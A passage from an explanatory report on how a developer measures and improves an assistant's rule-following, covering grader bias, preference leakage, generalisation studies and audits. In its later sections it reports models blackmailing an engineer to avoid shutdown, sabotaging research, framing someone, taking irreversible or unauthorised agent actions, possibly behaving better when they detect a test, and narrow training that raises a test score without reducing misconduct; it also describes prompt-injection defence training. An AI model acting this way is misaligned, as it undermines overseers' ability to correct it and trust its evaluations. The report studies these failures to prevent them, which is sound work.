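The correction requires people to label some replies. At 95% compliance, a random sample of 100 replies includes about five violations, too few to measure $f$, the share of violations the grader passes. If the grader passes two of those five, the 95% Wilson interval for $f$ runs from 12% to 77%. If the grader passes 95.6% of all replies ($r$) and 98% of compliant ones ($s$), true compliance is 97% at the low end of that interval and 89% at the high end. Finding 100 violations by random sampling would take about 2,000 labels.

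Collecting violations deliberately takes less work, for example by taking them from the untrained model or early checkpoints, or by having people write them. But they have to resemble the trained model's own mistakes. A grader might catch every blunt violation from the untrained model ("Yes, take half") but pass most of the trained model's violations if those begin with a refusal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for two models can bias the comparison if the grader treats their replies differently.

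The developer also needs an accurate value for $s$, especially when compliance is high. If $s$ were 95% instead of 98%, the same reported rate of 95.6% would give a corrected compliance of 101%, which is impossible.

All three estimates add uncertainty to the result. If they come from separate samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)+p^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)+(1-p)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}{(s-f)^2}$$

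where the hats mark estimates. Suppose the developer grades 1,000 replies automatically, measures $s$ on 200 compliant ones and measures $f$ on 100 violations. The corrected 95% then has a margin of about 4.8 points either way, compared with 1.3 points for the uncorrected rate. More than half of that variance comes from $s$, because its error counts for far more than that of $f$ when most replies comply. Dividing by $s-f$ doubles the margin again, so a weak grader is costly even after correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for deciding how many human labels to spend on each group.

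### Training that suits the grader

Fine-tuning can raise $f$, the share of violations the grader passes, without making the model more compliant. All the pharmacy's dosing examples start with a refusal, and Qi and colleagues' work suggests that safety training changes a model's opening words most. Suppose the model learns to begin every reply to a dosing question with "I can't advise" but gives out doses as often as before. True compliance stays at 80%. If the grader passed 30% of the old violations but passes 60% of the new ones, which are harder to spot because they open with a refusal, the reported rate rises from 84.4% to 90.4%.

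This problem can get worse when a developer uses the same model to write the training conversations, discard the bad ones and later judge the results. If that model doesn't classify "many people do take half a tablet" as a recommendation, it will leave such sentences in the training data. The pharmacy's assistant will then learn to write them, and the same model will pass them when it judges the assistant's replies.

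*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these fine-tuned "students" against each other on two general chat benchmarks. The leakage score compares two judges' win rates for the same student. It is the percentage by which the rate from the student's own teacher exceeds the average of the two rates. For example, if the average is 50%, a score of 24% means that the student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other model does.

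These are the scores for Mistral 7B with GPT and Gemini models as teachers and judges:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | SFT | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | SFT | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | SFT | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | SFT | 2.8% |
| Same model | Direct preference optimization | 5.2% |

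SFT, the method the pharmacy used, produced far more leakage than preference training. The effect was not universal, since the scores between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero for both students. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the leakage roughly in proportion.

The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' replies, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified the writer of a reply 82% of the time, so the students had picked up some recognisable habits. When Li, Sun and colleagues used another model to remove stylistic habits from the replies, the leakage between the GPT and Gemini models fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

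These results concern which of two chat replies a judge prefers, so they don't show how many points leakage would add to a compliance rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls it a conflict of interest when a model evaluates the safety of a closely related model, but it argues this without measuring it. In the chat comparisons, leakage was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and larger for subjective ones, such as writing. This suggests that leakage is a bigger concern for the pharmacy's rules 5 and 6 than for dosing advice, where judging is less subjective.

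### Good replies that fail

Graders can also make a model look worse than it is. The post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a student project on whether harmless fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The students trained Qwen3-4B on several ordinary datasets, including fiction and database queries, and used GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o marked some replies as misaligned because they drifted into storytelling or answered a normal question with a database query. The students did not count these replies as misalignment, nor did they count a bad answer about an electrical outlet that came from ignorance.

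The students then told the judge what the model had been trained on and which kinds of replies to disregard, and the measured rate fell. This was expected, since the new instructions excluded those replies, but the students also read samples and found that the judge was excluding the replies they intended. One of the researchers behind the original test commented that its judge already had a separate label for irrelevant code, and that such errors matter most when someone claims that one model is worse than another.

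*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found many false alarms in jailbreak tests. In the study, people relabeled 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had marked harmful. The paper reports that 1,437 of them, or 78%, were harmful, but 1,437 is only 22% of the total. The lower figure fits the paper's remark that there were fewer replies at each higher level of harm. If that figure is right, nearly four out of five replies that the judge marked harmful were harmless. Four other graders did only slightly better than chance at separating the harmful replies from the harmless ones.

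This test was very hard because some of the attacks garble a model's output or try thousands of variations until a judge reports success, and because the researchers left out every reply that the first judge had passed, including all the obvious refusals it recognised. The pharmacy's grader would face much easier material, but the study is still a good reason to read some replies before believing a bad score. It also makes it less surprising that one grader rated the R1-ACT model discussed earlier as safe while another, on different prompts, often rated it harmful.

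### Checking the grader

Automated grading is often good enough for clear cases. On the original replies in the classifier test, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed with the human majority 92% and 93% of the time. Eight of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges were also consistent, changing fewer than 2% of their verdicts when they judged the same pairs again. A developer comparing this week's checkpoint with last week's can learn a lot from a fixed, imperfect grader, as long as the style of the replies hasn't changed.

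Programs should do as much of the marking as they can. Besides checking rules 1 and 2, they can help with rule 4, for example by searching every reply for patients' names and medicines if the test uses invented patients. For the remaining rules, the judge is less likely to make a mistake on a narrow question than on a broad one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether a reply contains a particular thing instead of whether it is safe. For rule 3, the question could be "Does the reply state or suggest how much of the medicine to take?", with "1" and "2" as the possible answers.

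The judge should come from a different family from the model that wrote the training data. Adding a second judge from the same family as the first seems to help only a little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), misleading cues biased a Qwen judge, and adding a check by a related model raised its accuracy on one type of cue from 66.5% to 74.0%. A check by GPT-4o did better on three of the four types. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between related models is not independent confirmation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a panel of three judges with opposite biases was more reliable than most single judges, but apologies still swayed it.

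The developer can also test the judge without human labels by changing the rule and checking whether the verdicts change, as Sadhu and colleagues recommend. The pharmacy could tell the judge that the assistant may promise refunds, then have it grade the same replies again. If the judge still fails every promise of a refund, it is probably not grading by the rule it was given. In the same study, asking a judge to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of the five models, and it made one of them less accurate.

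Human labels are still necessary, and the labelers should not know which model wrote a reply or how the grader scored it. In the example with 1,000 replies, a labeler could check all 44 that the grader failed and a random 200 of the 956 it passed. This is a stratified sample, in which each group is sampled at its own rate. The labeler would find about 19 compliant replies among the 44 failures and about five violations among the 200 passes. Five in 200 corresponds to about 24 in 956, so the estimate of compliance is (956 − 24 + 19) / 1,000, or 95.1%.

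That takes 244 labels and has a margin of about 2.3 points either way, roughly half the margin of the correction formula with 300 labels. It also uses the trained model's own replies, so the developer doesn't have to find realistic violations elsewhere. But it requires a new sample for every model, while the formula lets the developer reuse the same $s$ and $f$ until the style of the replies changes.

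Two people should label some of the same replies independently. If they often disagree about rule 6, the pharmacy needs to write a clearer rule before it can measure how well any model follows it.

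## What happens on unfamiliar prompts, tasks and conversations

Once the pharmacy trusts its grader, it can measure how well the model follows the rules on prompts unlike its own 300. Each study below tests a model on something that differs from its training, such as the rules, the task or the conversation. None matches the pharmacy's case. The closest study trained a model on 500 examples but added reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The others used thousands of examples or more.

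A low score on an unfamiliar test can have two causes. The model may lack training on that kind of prompt, or the prompts may be harder for any model. To separate the two, a developer can train a second model on the new kind and give both models the new test. If $S_{A\to B}$ is the score on prompts of kind $B$ after training on kind $A$, then

$$\underbrace{S_{A\to A}-S_{A\to B}}_{\text{drop}}=\underbrace{(S_{B\to B}-S_{A\to B})}_{\text{shortfall}}+\underbrace{(S_{A\to A}-S_{B\to B})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

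Most studies report only how much a model's score drops on unfamiliar prompts, not how much of the drop comes from those prompts being harder. Suppose the pharmacy's model scores 95% on short messages and 70% on requests for leaflets. If a model trained on leaflet requests scores only 80% on them, then 15 points of the 25-point drop come from leaflets being harder, and better training data could recover only about 10.

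### New formatting instructions

By 2025, even some models with 2 billion weights scored above 80% on IFEval, a test of 25 types of checkable instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could follow checkable instructions in general or only those 25 types. Its benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French.

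They also trained several models with reinforcement learning on roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. A program checked each reply and rewarded the model for meeting the constraints. The training constraints covered IFEval's 25 types and 29 others, but none of IFBench's 58.

| Model | RL on constraints | IFEval | IFBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version) | No | 81.1% | 25.5% | 55.6 points |
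| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version) | Yes | 92.2% | 44.6% | 47.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | No | 74.7% | 31.3% | 43.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Yes | 89.1% | 45.9% | 43.2 points |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | No | 61.7% | 16.7% | 45.0 points |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | Yes | 74.5% | 44.6% | 29.9 points |

The Tülu figures come from the paper's results tables and differ slightly from those in its introduction. Two commercial models from early 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also scored below 50% on IFBench. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

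Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, but they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, so part of the drop comes from the difference in difficulty. The training also carried over to new constraints better than the drops suggest. All three models gained at least as many points on the new constraints as on the familiar ones, and OLMo gained more than twice as many. The 29 extra types of constraint probably helped, because the researchers designed them to teach skills such as counting and copying, which IFBench also tests.

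Other experiments in the paper kept the test fixed and changed the training, which gives a fairer comparison. In one, for instance, the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and the test prompts set limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range like this consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better.

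In another experiment, the researchers removed one category of constraint from the training data at a time. Leaving out length limits or required keywords hurt IFEval scores the most, while leaving out rules about capital letters or set formats made almost no difference. So a developer can't assume that all formatting rules carry over equally well.

The familiar test, IFEval, also overstated the advantage of RL over direct preference optimization (DPO). When the researchers trained Tülu on the same prompts with each method, RL scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only 1.3 points higher on the new instructions in IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%).

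RL also made some replies worse. One prompt combined a maths problem about a flower shop with a list of required words, and the trained model answered by repeating the words over and over. A judge that ignored the constraints preferred the replies from before training. The pharmacy's compliance rate also doesn't measure whether a reply is useful.

### Rules that change after training

Suppose all 300 replies in a model's training set end with a pharmacy's phone number, "555-0142". If the number changes and the developer puts the new one in the system prompt, the model could print either number, because its training examples fit "end with the number you were given" and "end with 555-0142" equally well.

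*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a card game. The model gets four cards and must make 24 from their values, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the changed test, the prompt gives their values as 11, 12 and 13.

In one example, the goal is to make 24 from a queen, a 2, a 3 and a 4. The training rule counts the queen as 10, so 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 is correct. The new rule counts it as 12, so the same sum makes 26, and a correct answer is 12 × (3 × 2 − 4). A model can find this answer if it has learned to read the rule from the prompt, but will fail if it has learned that a queen is worth 10.

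Chu and colleagues found that SFT improved play under the training rule but made it worse under the new one, while RL improved both. They saw the same pattern in a navigation task when they changed how the model had to express directions. But they found that RL needed some SFT first to teach the model a stable output format.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the general conclusion. It used the same card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and traced much of the failure to training prompts that always stated the same rule. When the training prompts varied the rule, SFT models followed new versions of it much better and did no worse on the original. Adding worked reasoning to the training replies helped with harder puzzles, such as hands of five cards. Models trained with both changes did at least as well as RL models on new rules and on harder puzzles.

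Varied prompts therefore close much of the gap for changed rules, and worked reasoning helps more when the task gets harder. The reply's explanation is convincing because a model can learn a constant rule without using the prompt's statement of it. The pharmacy can apply this by putting a different phone number in each training conversation's system prompt and ending the reply with that number, so that the model can predict the last line only by copying from the prompt. But both papers used puzzles with exact answers, so they are weaker evidence about rules such as not presenting a guess as a fact.

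### A new kind of document

The next study used an amount of data closer to the pharmacy's. In *Identify, Classify, Act*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle documents that contain instructions. The model should follow instructions that are part of the job, such as a colleague's note to attach the latest contract, and ignore those that an outsider has planted to divert it, an attack known as prompt injection.

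In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on four kinds of document: emails, documentation for software interfaces (APIs), medical guidance and passages for answering factual questions. They trained another copy on emails alone and tested it on all four. Both copies went through SFT and then RL, with a judge model scoring the replies. The paper gives the size of the email set as 900 examples, but it also says that only 500 examples of each kind were for training the model, and the rest were for validation and training the judge.

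The main measure, controlled compliance, combines how often the model follows useful instructions with how often it rejects planted ones.

| Test documents | Untrained model | Trained on email only | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.70 | 0.91 or 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Programming documentation | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Medical guidance | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Factual questions | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

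The email-only model's score on email is 0.91 in the text but 0.95 in the table. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because in the table's other three rows for this model, the score matches the average of the two rates behind it, and for email that average is 91.0%.

The average on the three unfamiliar kinds of document was 0.81, which is 10 points below the figure in the text and 14 points below the figure in the table. The underlying rates support the smaller drop, since both fell by about 10 points. Rejection of planted instructions fell from 91.8% to 82.1%, and compliance with useful ones fell from 90.2% to 80.0%.

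A shortfall can also be calculated here, because the other copy was trained on all four kinds of document. That copy averaged 0.91 on the three kinds the email-only copy hadn't seen, so the shortfall is again 10 points. The match suggests that these three kinds were not much harder than emails. But the copy trained on all four kinds had four times as many examples, so some of the shortfall may come from the email-only copy having less data.

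Training on email alone still raised the average on the other three kinds from 0.66 to 0.81, about 60% of the improvement from training on all four. This is encouraging for the pharmacy, because it suggests that a model can apply a learned distinction to new material, though the RL stage may account for some of the gain.

Shi and colleagues also tested how a model handles two familiar kinds of instruction when they appear together for the first time. A model whose training data included both useful and planted instructions, but never in the same document, rejected 82.6% of planted instructions and followed 84.2% of useful ones. When the training documents contained both, the rates were 91.2% and 89.5%. The pharmacy's data have the same gap, as the message about both closing time and a missed tablet showed.

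Moving the planted instruction did no harm. The model was trained with the instruction in the middle of the document, and it rejected 91.2% of planted instructions there, 92.6% at the beginning and 93.4% at the end. Some differences between training and test make the task easier.

### Requests outside the assistant's job

An older study had much less favourable results. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model do only a few tasks and refuse everything else. A shop might want this so that its assistant doesn't write computer programs for customers.

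One study trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 2,048 prompts that it should answer and 2,048 that it should refuse, always with the words "I cannot answer that." In one version, the model was trained to do language tasks, such as summarising articles and judging the sentiment of reviews, and to refuse maths and program execution. The other version swapped the two groups. The test on unfamiliar prompts used kinds of request from neither group, including general questions and everyday requests such as recipes.

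| Permitted tasks | Method | Refuses familiar off-task requests | Refuses unfamiliar off-task requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | System prompt only | 70% | 42% |
| Language | SFT | 95% | 28% |
| Language | DPO | 100% | 54% |
| Maths and programs | System prompt only | 33% | 28% |
| Maths and programs | SFT | 99% | 52% |
| Maths and programs | DPO | 100% | 78% |

After SFT, the model in the language version refused 95% of familiar off-task requests but only 28% of unfamiliar ones, a drop of 67 points. In the other version, the drop was 47 points. With only a system prompt, the same model refused 42% of the unfamiliar requests in the language version. These rates varied a lot between kinds of request (±16 points for the 28% and ±11 for the 42%), so the training may not have made matters worse. But it clearly hadn't taught the model to refuse everything off-task.

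Difficulty probably doesn't explain most of this drop, because the correct reply was always the same short sentence and the system prompt stated the restriction in both training and testing. In the language version, a better explanation is that the model learned to refuse only maths and programs.

More examples of the same kinds of request would probably not have helped much. In other experiments, SFT did better on unfamiliar requests when the same number of refusals (2,048) covered more kinds of task. Yunis and colleagues also found that most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, although results for some tasks were noisy.

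A separate classifier was better at recognising unfamiliar requests. It used the unaltered model's internal activity to decide whether to answer, and refused 91% of them in the language version and 93% in the other. However, in the language version it also refused 19% of the requests it should have allowed, compared with 1% for SFT.

Mistral-7B-Instruct is an old model, and newer ones are likely to obey such a system prompt more often. But the problem with the training data remains, because a pharmacy that teaches its assistant to refuse requests for poems and homework help has given it little evidence about how to handle requests for legal advice.

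### More rules at once

The pharmacy has six rules, but its owner may want to add more. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts that people had written for real assistants and found that they contained 5.1 guardrails on average. A guardrail, in their usage, is an instruction that a grader can mark as followed or broken.

To test larger numbers of guardrails, the researchers added between one and 20 to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each guardrail required the model to produce certain text under a certain condition, so a simple program could check it. The tester triggered every guardrail in turn, and the researchers ran 100 conversations for each number of guardrails. The pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, approached zero as the number of guardrails rose towards 20. The researchers had not trained any of these models for the test.

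A conversation passed only if the model followed every guardrail in it, so the pass rate can be low even if the model follows most guardrails. If a model follows each of $G$ guardrails with probability $q$, and its failures are independent, the pass rate is $q^G$.

| Chance of following each guardrail | 1 guardrail | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
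| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If a model always follows 80% of its guardrails, its pass rate would therefore fall almost to zero as guardrails are added, even though it gets no worse at following individual rules. Mu and colleagues suggest that too many guardrails overwhelm a model's "working memory". They may be right, but the pass rate can't show whether they are. A separate score for each guardrail would, especially if the researchers also varied the length of the conversation independently, since more guardrails also meant more messages in their test.

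The strict measure can still be the right one for the pharmacy. A customer who asks six questions has six chances to get a bad answer, and one wrong dose is a failure even if the other five replies are good.

The researchers did not report how their fine-tuned models did in the adventure game, so the study does not show how much training would reduce the loss seen with 20 guardrails. They did test the models on other material, and the table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after SFT on about 151,000 examples and then DPO on about 30,000 pairs.

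| Test | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests under 14 new system prompts | 47.3% | 50.6% | 66.9% |
| The same system prompts, with demonstrations of unrelated tasks | 61.9% | 29.2% | 81.0% |
| Checkable constraints in the system prompt | 66.2% | 64.3% | 83.8% |
| Rules for games and security tasks, with users who try to break them | 54.9% | 78.7% | 83.2% |

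SFT alone greatly improved the score on the last test, barely improved it on the first, and sharply lowered it on the second. In the second test, the conversation includes five to 20 examples of some other task, such as translation, and the model has to keep to its original job. About 87% of the SFT training examples were single exchanges, while half of these test cases spread the other task's examples over several turns, which may explain part of the drop. DPO without the SFT stage scored 83.3% on this test, so SFT was not needed for a good result.

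GPT-4o wrote many of the compliant training replies and also judged the first two tests, so those results may favour the fine-tuned models. Programs could mark the other two tests, and the combined training produced large gains on those too. This training improved how well the model followed system prompts that were not in its training data, but it used several hundred times as much data as the pharmacy has.

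### Longer conversations and pressure

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared training on single messages with training on short conversations. In the conversations, the model answers a request and the user then asks it to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. The table gives IFEval scores for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct after RL.

| Training data | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 89.1% | 85.2% |
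| Conversations | 81.5% | 90.2% |
| Both | 86.6% | 89.5% |

Training only on single messages scored 5.0 points lower in conversations than training on conversations did, and training only on conversations scored 7.6 points lower on single messages than training on single messages did. Training on both formats removed most of the shortfall. On IFBench's conversations, however, training on single messages did slightly better than training on conversations (71.7% against 68.6%). These conversations have only three turns, and the user cooperates.

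People may repeat a request, object to a refusal, claim special circumstances or ask the same question in a different way. To test the model's behaviour under such pressure, researchers increasingly use an auditing agent, a language model that plays the user and adapts each message to the previous reply.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) used an auditing agent called Petri to test models against their developers' published rules. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. Petri pressured the models over several turns, and an additional search looked for failures in single replies. The researchers then checked suspected violations against the text of the rules.

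| Rules | Model | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 205 tenets | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% |
| Anthropic, 205 tenets | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI, 197 tenets | GPT-4o | 11.7% |
| OpenAI, 197 tenets | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 3.6% |

A model can evidently follow a couple of hundred rules fairly well under pressure. This doesn't contradict the adventure game results, because a model passed that test only if it made no mistakes in a whole conversation with all the guardrails active. A violation rate across separate scenarios is a much more lenient measure, and these models are also more recent.

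The audit is weak evidence about fine-tuning on a small set of examples. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models in many stages, including RL, on far more data than the pharmacy could collect. The researchers couldn't determine whether the improvement came from training on the rules or from better training in general. The newer models may also have behaved better because they detected that they were being tested. The audit also has no matching score on familiar prompts, so we can't calculate a drop.

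The remaining failures still matter for the pharmacy. They included invented figures stated with false precision, which rule 5 forbids, and irreversible actions by models working as agents. If the pharmacy's assistant can issue refunds or approve refills, it could take an irreversible action by breaking rule 6.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested whether benchmark improvements on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty, survived a similar audit. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented and tested training methods for these faults. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model, usually one with 2 to 4 billion weights. The methods could use any training technique, not only SFT, but could not use benchmark data or replies from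 a stronger model.

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault at once. For a benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had closed:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ values. If a method closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore had to reduce the fault on every benchmark to score above zero. The pharmacy could use the same score to combine results from short messages, leaflets and long conversations.

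The best method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. In Petri audits of one, three and five turns, these methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and length. The researchers also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which improved too.

The training's breadth seems to have mattered. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. (The next section covers Anthropic's own experiments with training on dilemmas that resemble the test.)

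These results are more encouraging than those from the card game or the task restriction, but they describe the best of many attempts. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per fault, and as Chen and colleagues point out, the highest score among so many is partly luck. The researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, but they didn't use the Petri results to choose anything, so the audit is the evidence least affected by selection. It shows improvement over an untrained model, a lower standard than keeping the whole benchmark gain. Five turns are also far fewer than the 40 messages a persistent customer might send.

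### Which changes cost most

The table includes only the studies that allow a drop or a shortfall to be calculated.

| What changed | Training | Drop | Shortfall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of off-task request | SFT on 4,096 prompts | 47 to 67 points | Unknown | Yunis and colleagues |
| Type of formatting constraint | RL on about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts | 30 to 48 points | Unknown | Pyatkin and colleagues |
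| Kind of document | SFT and RL on 500 examples | 10 to 14 points | 10 points | Shi and colleagues |
| Single messages or conversations | RL, amount not stated for this comparison | 4 to 9 points | 5 to 8 points | Pyatkin and colleagues |

Performance fell most when the model had to refuse kinds of request that its training had never marked as forbidden. The next largest drop was on new formatting constraints, though an unknown part of it was due to the difficulty of those constraints. Performance fell much less when the model had to make the same distinction as in training in a new kind of document, or follow the same constraints in a short conversation.

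That order is plausible, but the sizes of the drops are not comparable because the studies used different measures (a refusal rate, the share of constraints met and a combined score) and different models, from Mistral 7B to Qwen3. The training method also changes with the task. The largest drops followed SFT alone, and the smallest followed RL. In the task-restriction study, the drop was 22 to 46 points with DPO and 47 to 67 with SFT, so the method evidently accounts for some of the difference.

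The effects of more rules and of sustained pressure can't be ranked with the others. The adventure game changed the number of rules and the length of the conversation together, and neither audit reports a score on familiar cases for comparison. Ranking these changes would require training one model on one small rule set, then varying the task, the number of rules and the conversation separately.

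Until then, the pharmacy should be most careful with requests like the leaflet, because none of its refusals involved that kind of task, just as none of Mistral's refusals involved recipes.

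## Which training data carries over, and whether the effect lasts

The pharmacy can add leaflet requests to its training data, but customers will always make requests the developer didn't anticipate. The pharmacy therefore needs examples that also improve replies to requests unlike those in the examples. The most detailed evidence on choosing such examples comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concerns a much more serious failure than a wrong dose.

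### Anthropic's experiments with temptation

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model works as an agent in an invented company. In one, the model learns from the company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

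The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its rate of misconduct over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average was 22% before further training.

The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A model responded to them, and a judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

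They then changed the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt during generation, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both versions, but with the instructions it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%. Some comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of transcripts probably doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%.

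The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In its conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains why the people who run the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Nobody threatens the assistant, and it has no chance to blackmail anyone.

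| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that discuss values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | Not stated | 2% |
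| Advice, without rewriting the responses | Not stated | 19% |

The last two rows come from leaving out steps in how Claude wrote the advice data. Claude normally drafted a prompt, improved it, and wrote a response under instructions to follow Anthropic's published constitution. It then rewrote the response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping the prompt improvement step made no clear difference, but without the final rewrite, the training achieved almost nothing.

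The three million tokens of advice data probably amount to more than a few hundred examples, though neither account gives the number of conversations. If the conversations were as long as the test-like transcripts, which averaged about 3,000 tokens, there would be about 1,000 of them. If they were as long as the one about the power grid, which has nearly 900 words, or perhaps 1,200 tokens, there would be about 2,500. The pharmacy's lisinopril pair has about 75 tokens, so 300 pairs of that length would contain less than a hundredth as much text as the advice data.

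### A better score on one test

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit that covered many kinds of misconduct and did not resemble the training data. Training on test-like scenarios improved the score on the three tests but not on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result, better even than the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

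So two models can both score about 1% on the same test and still behave differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The pharmacy would run the same risk if it added leaflet requests to the training data only to raise a poor leaflet score.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios similar to those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for its models since Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on test-like scenarios, so its score is weaker evidence than those of later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer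 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that even those later models sometimes took unauthorised actions in new scenarios designed to find failures.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly. Kutasov and colleagues say that they tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, and that other developers' models may respond differently. The comparison is still valuable, because a developer that only wanted a good test score could have stopped at the test-like data.

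### Training on documents about the rules

Kutasov's team suspected that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, wherever later training left a gap. Sonnet 4's results on one sabotage test support this, since it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tried to change those expectations with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, stories or reports about how it should behave. The documents included blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and fiction about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of documents that included many of these stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target the situations in the tests. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters handle difficult conversations calmly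 reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents with conversations as ways to teach facts. To make each conversation, Claude wrote a question that a lightly reworded version of a document would answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers think this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while conversations mainly teach them how to use facts they have already learned. By that reasoning, the pharmacy should use documents to train a model on a fact such as a medicine's reclassification.

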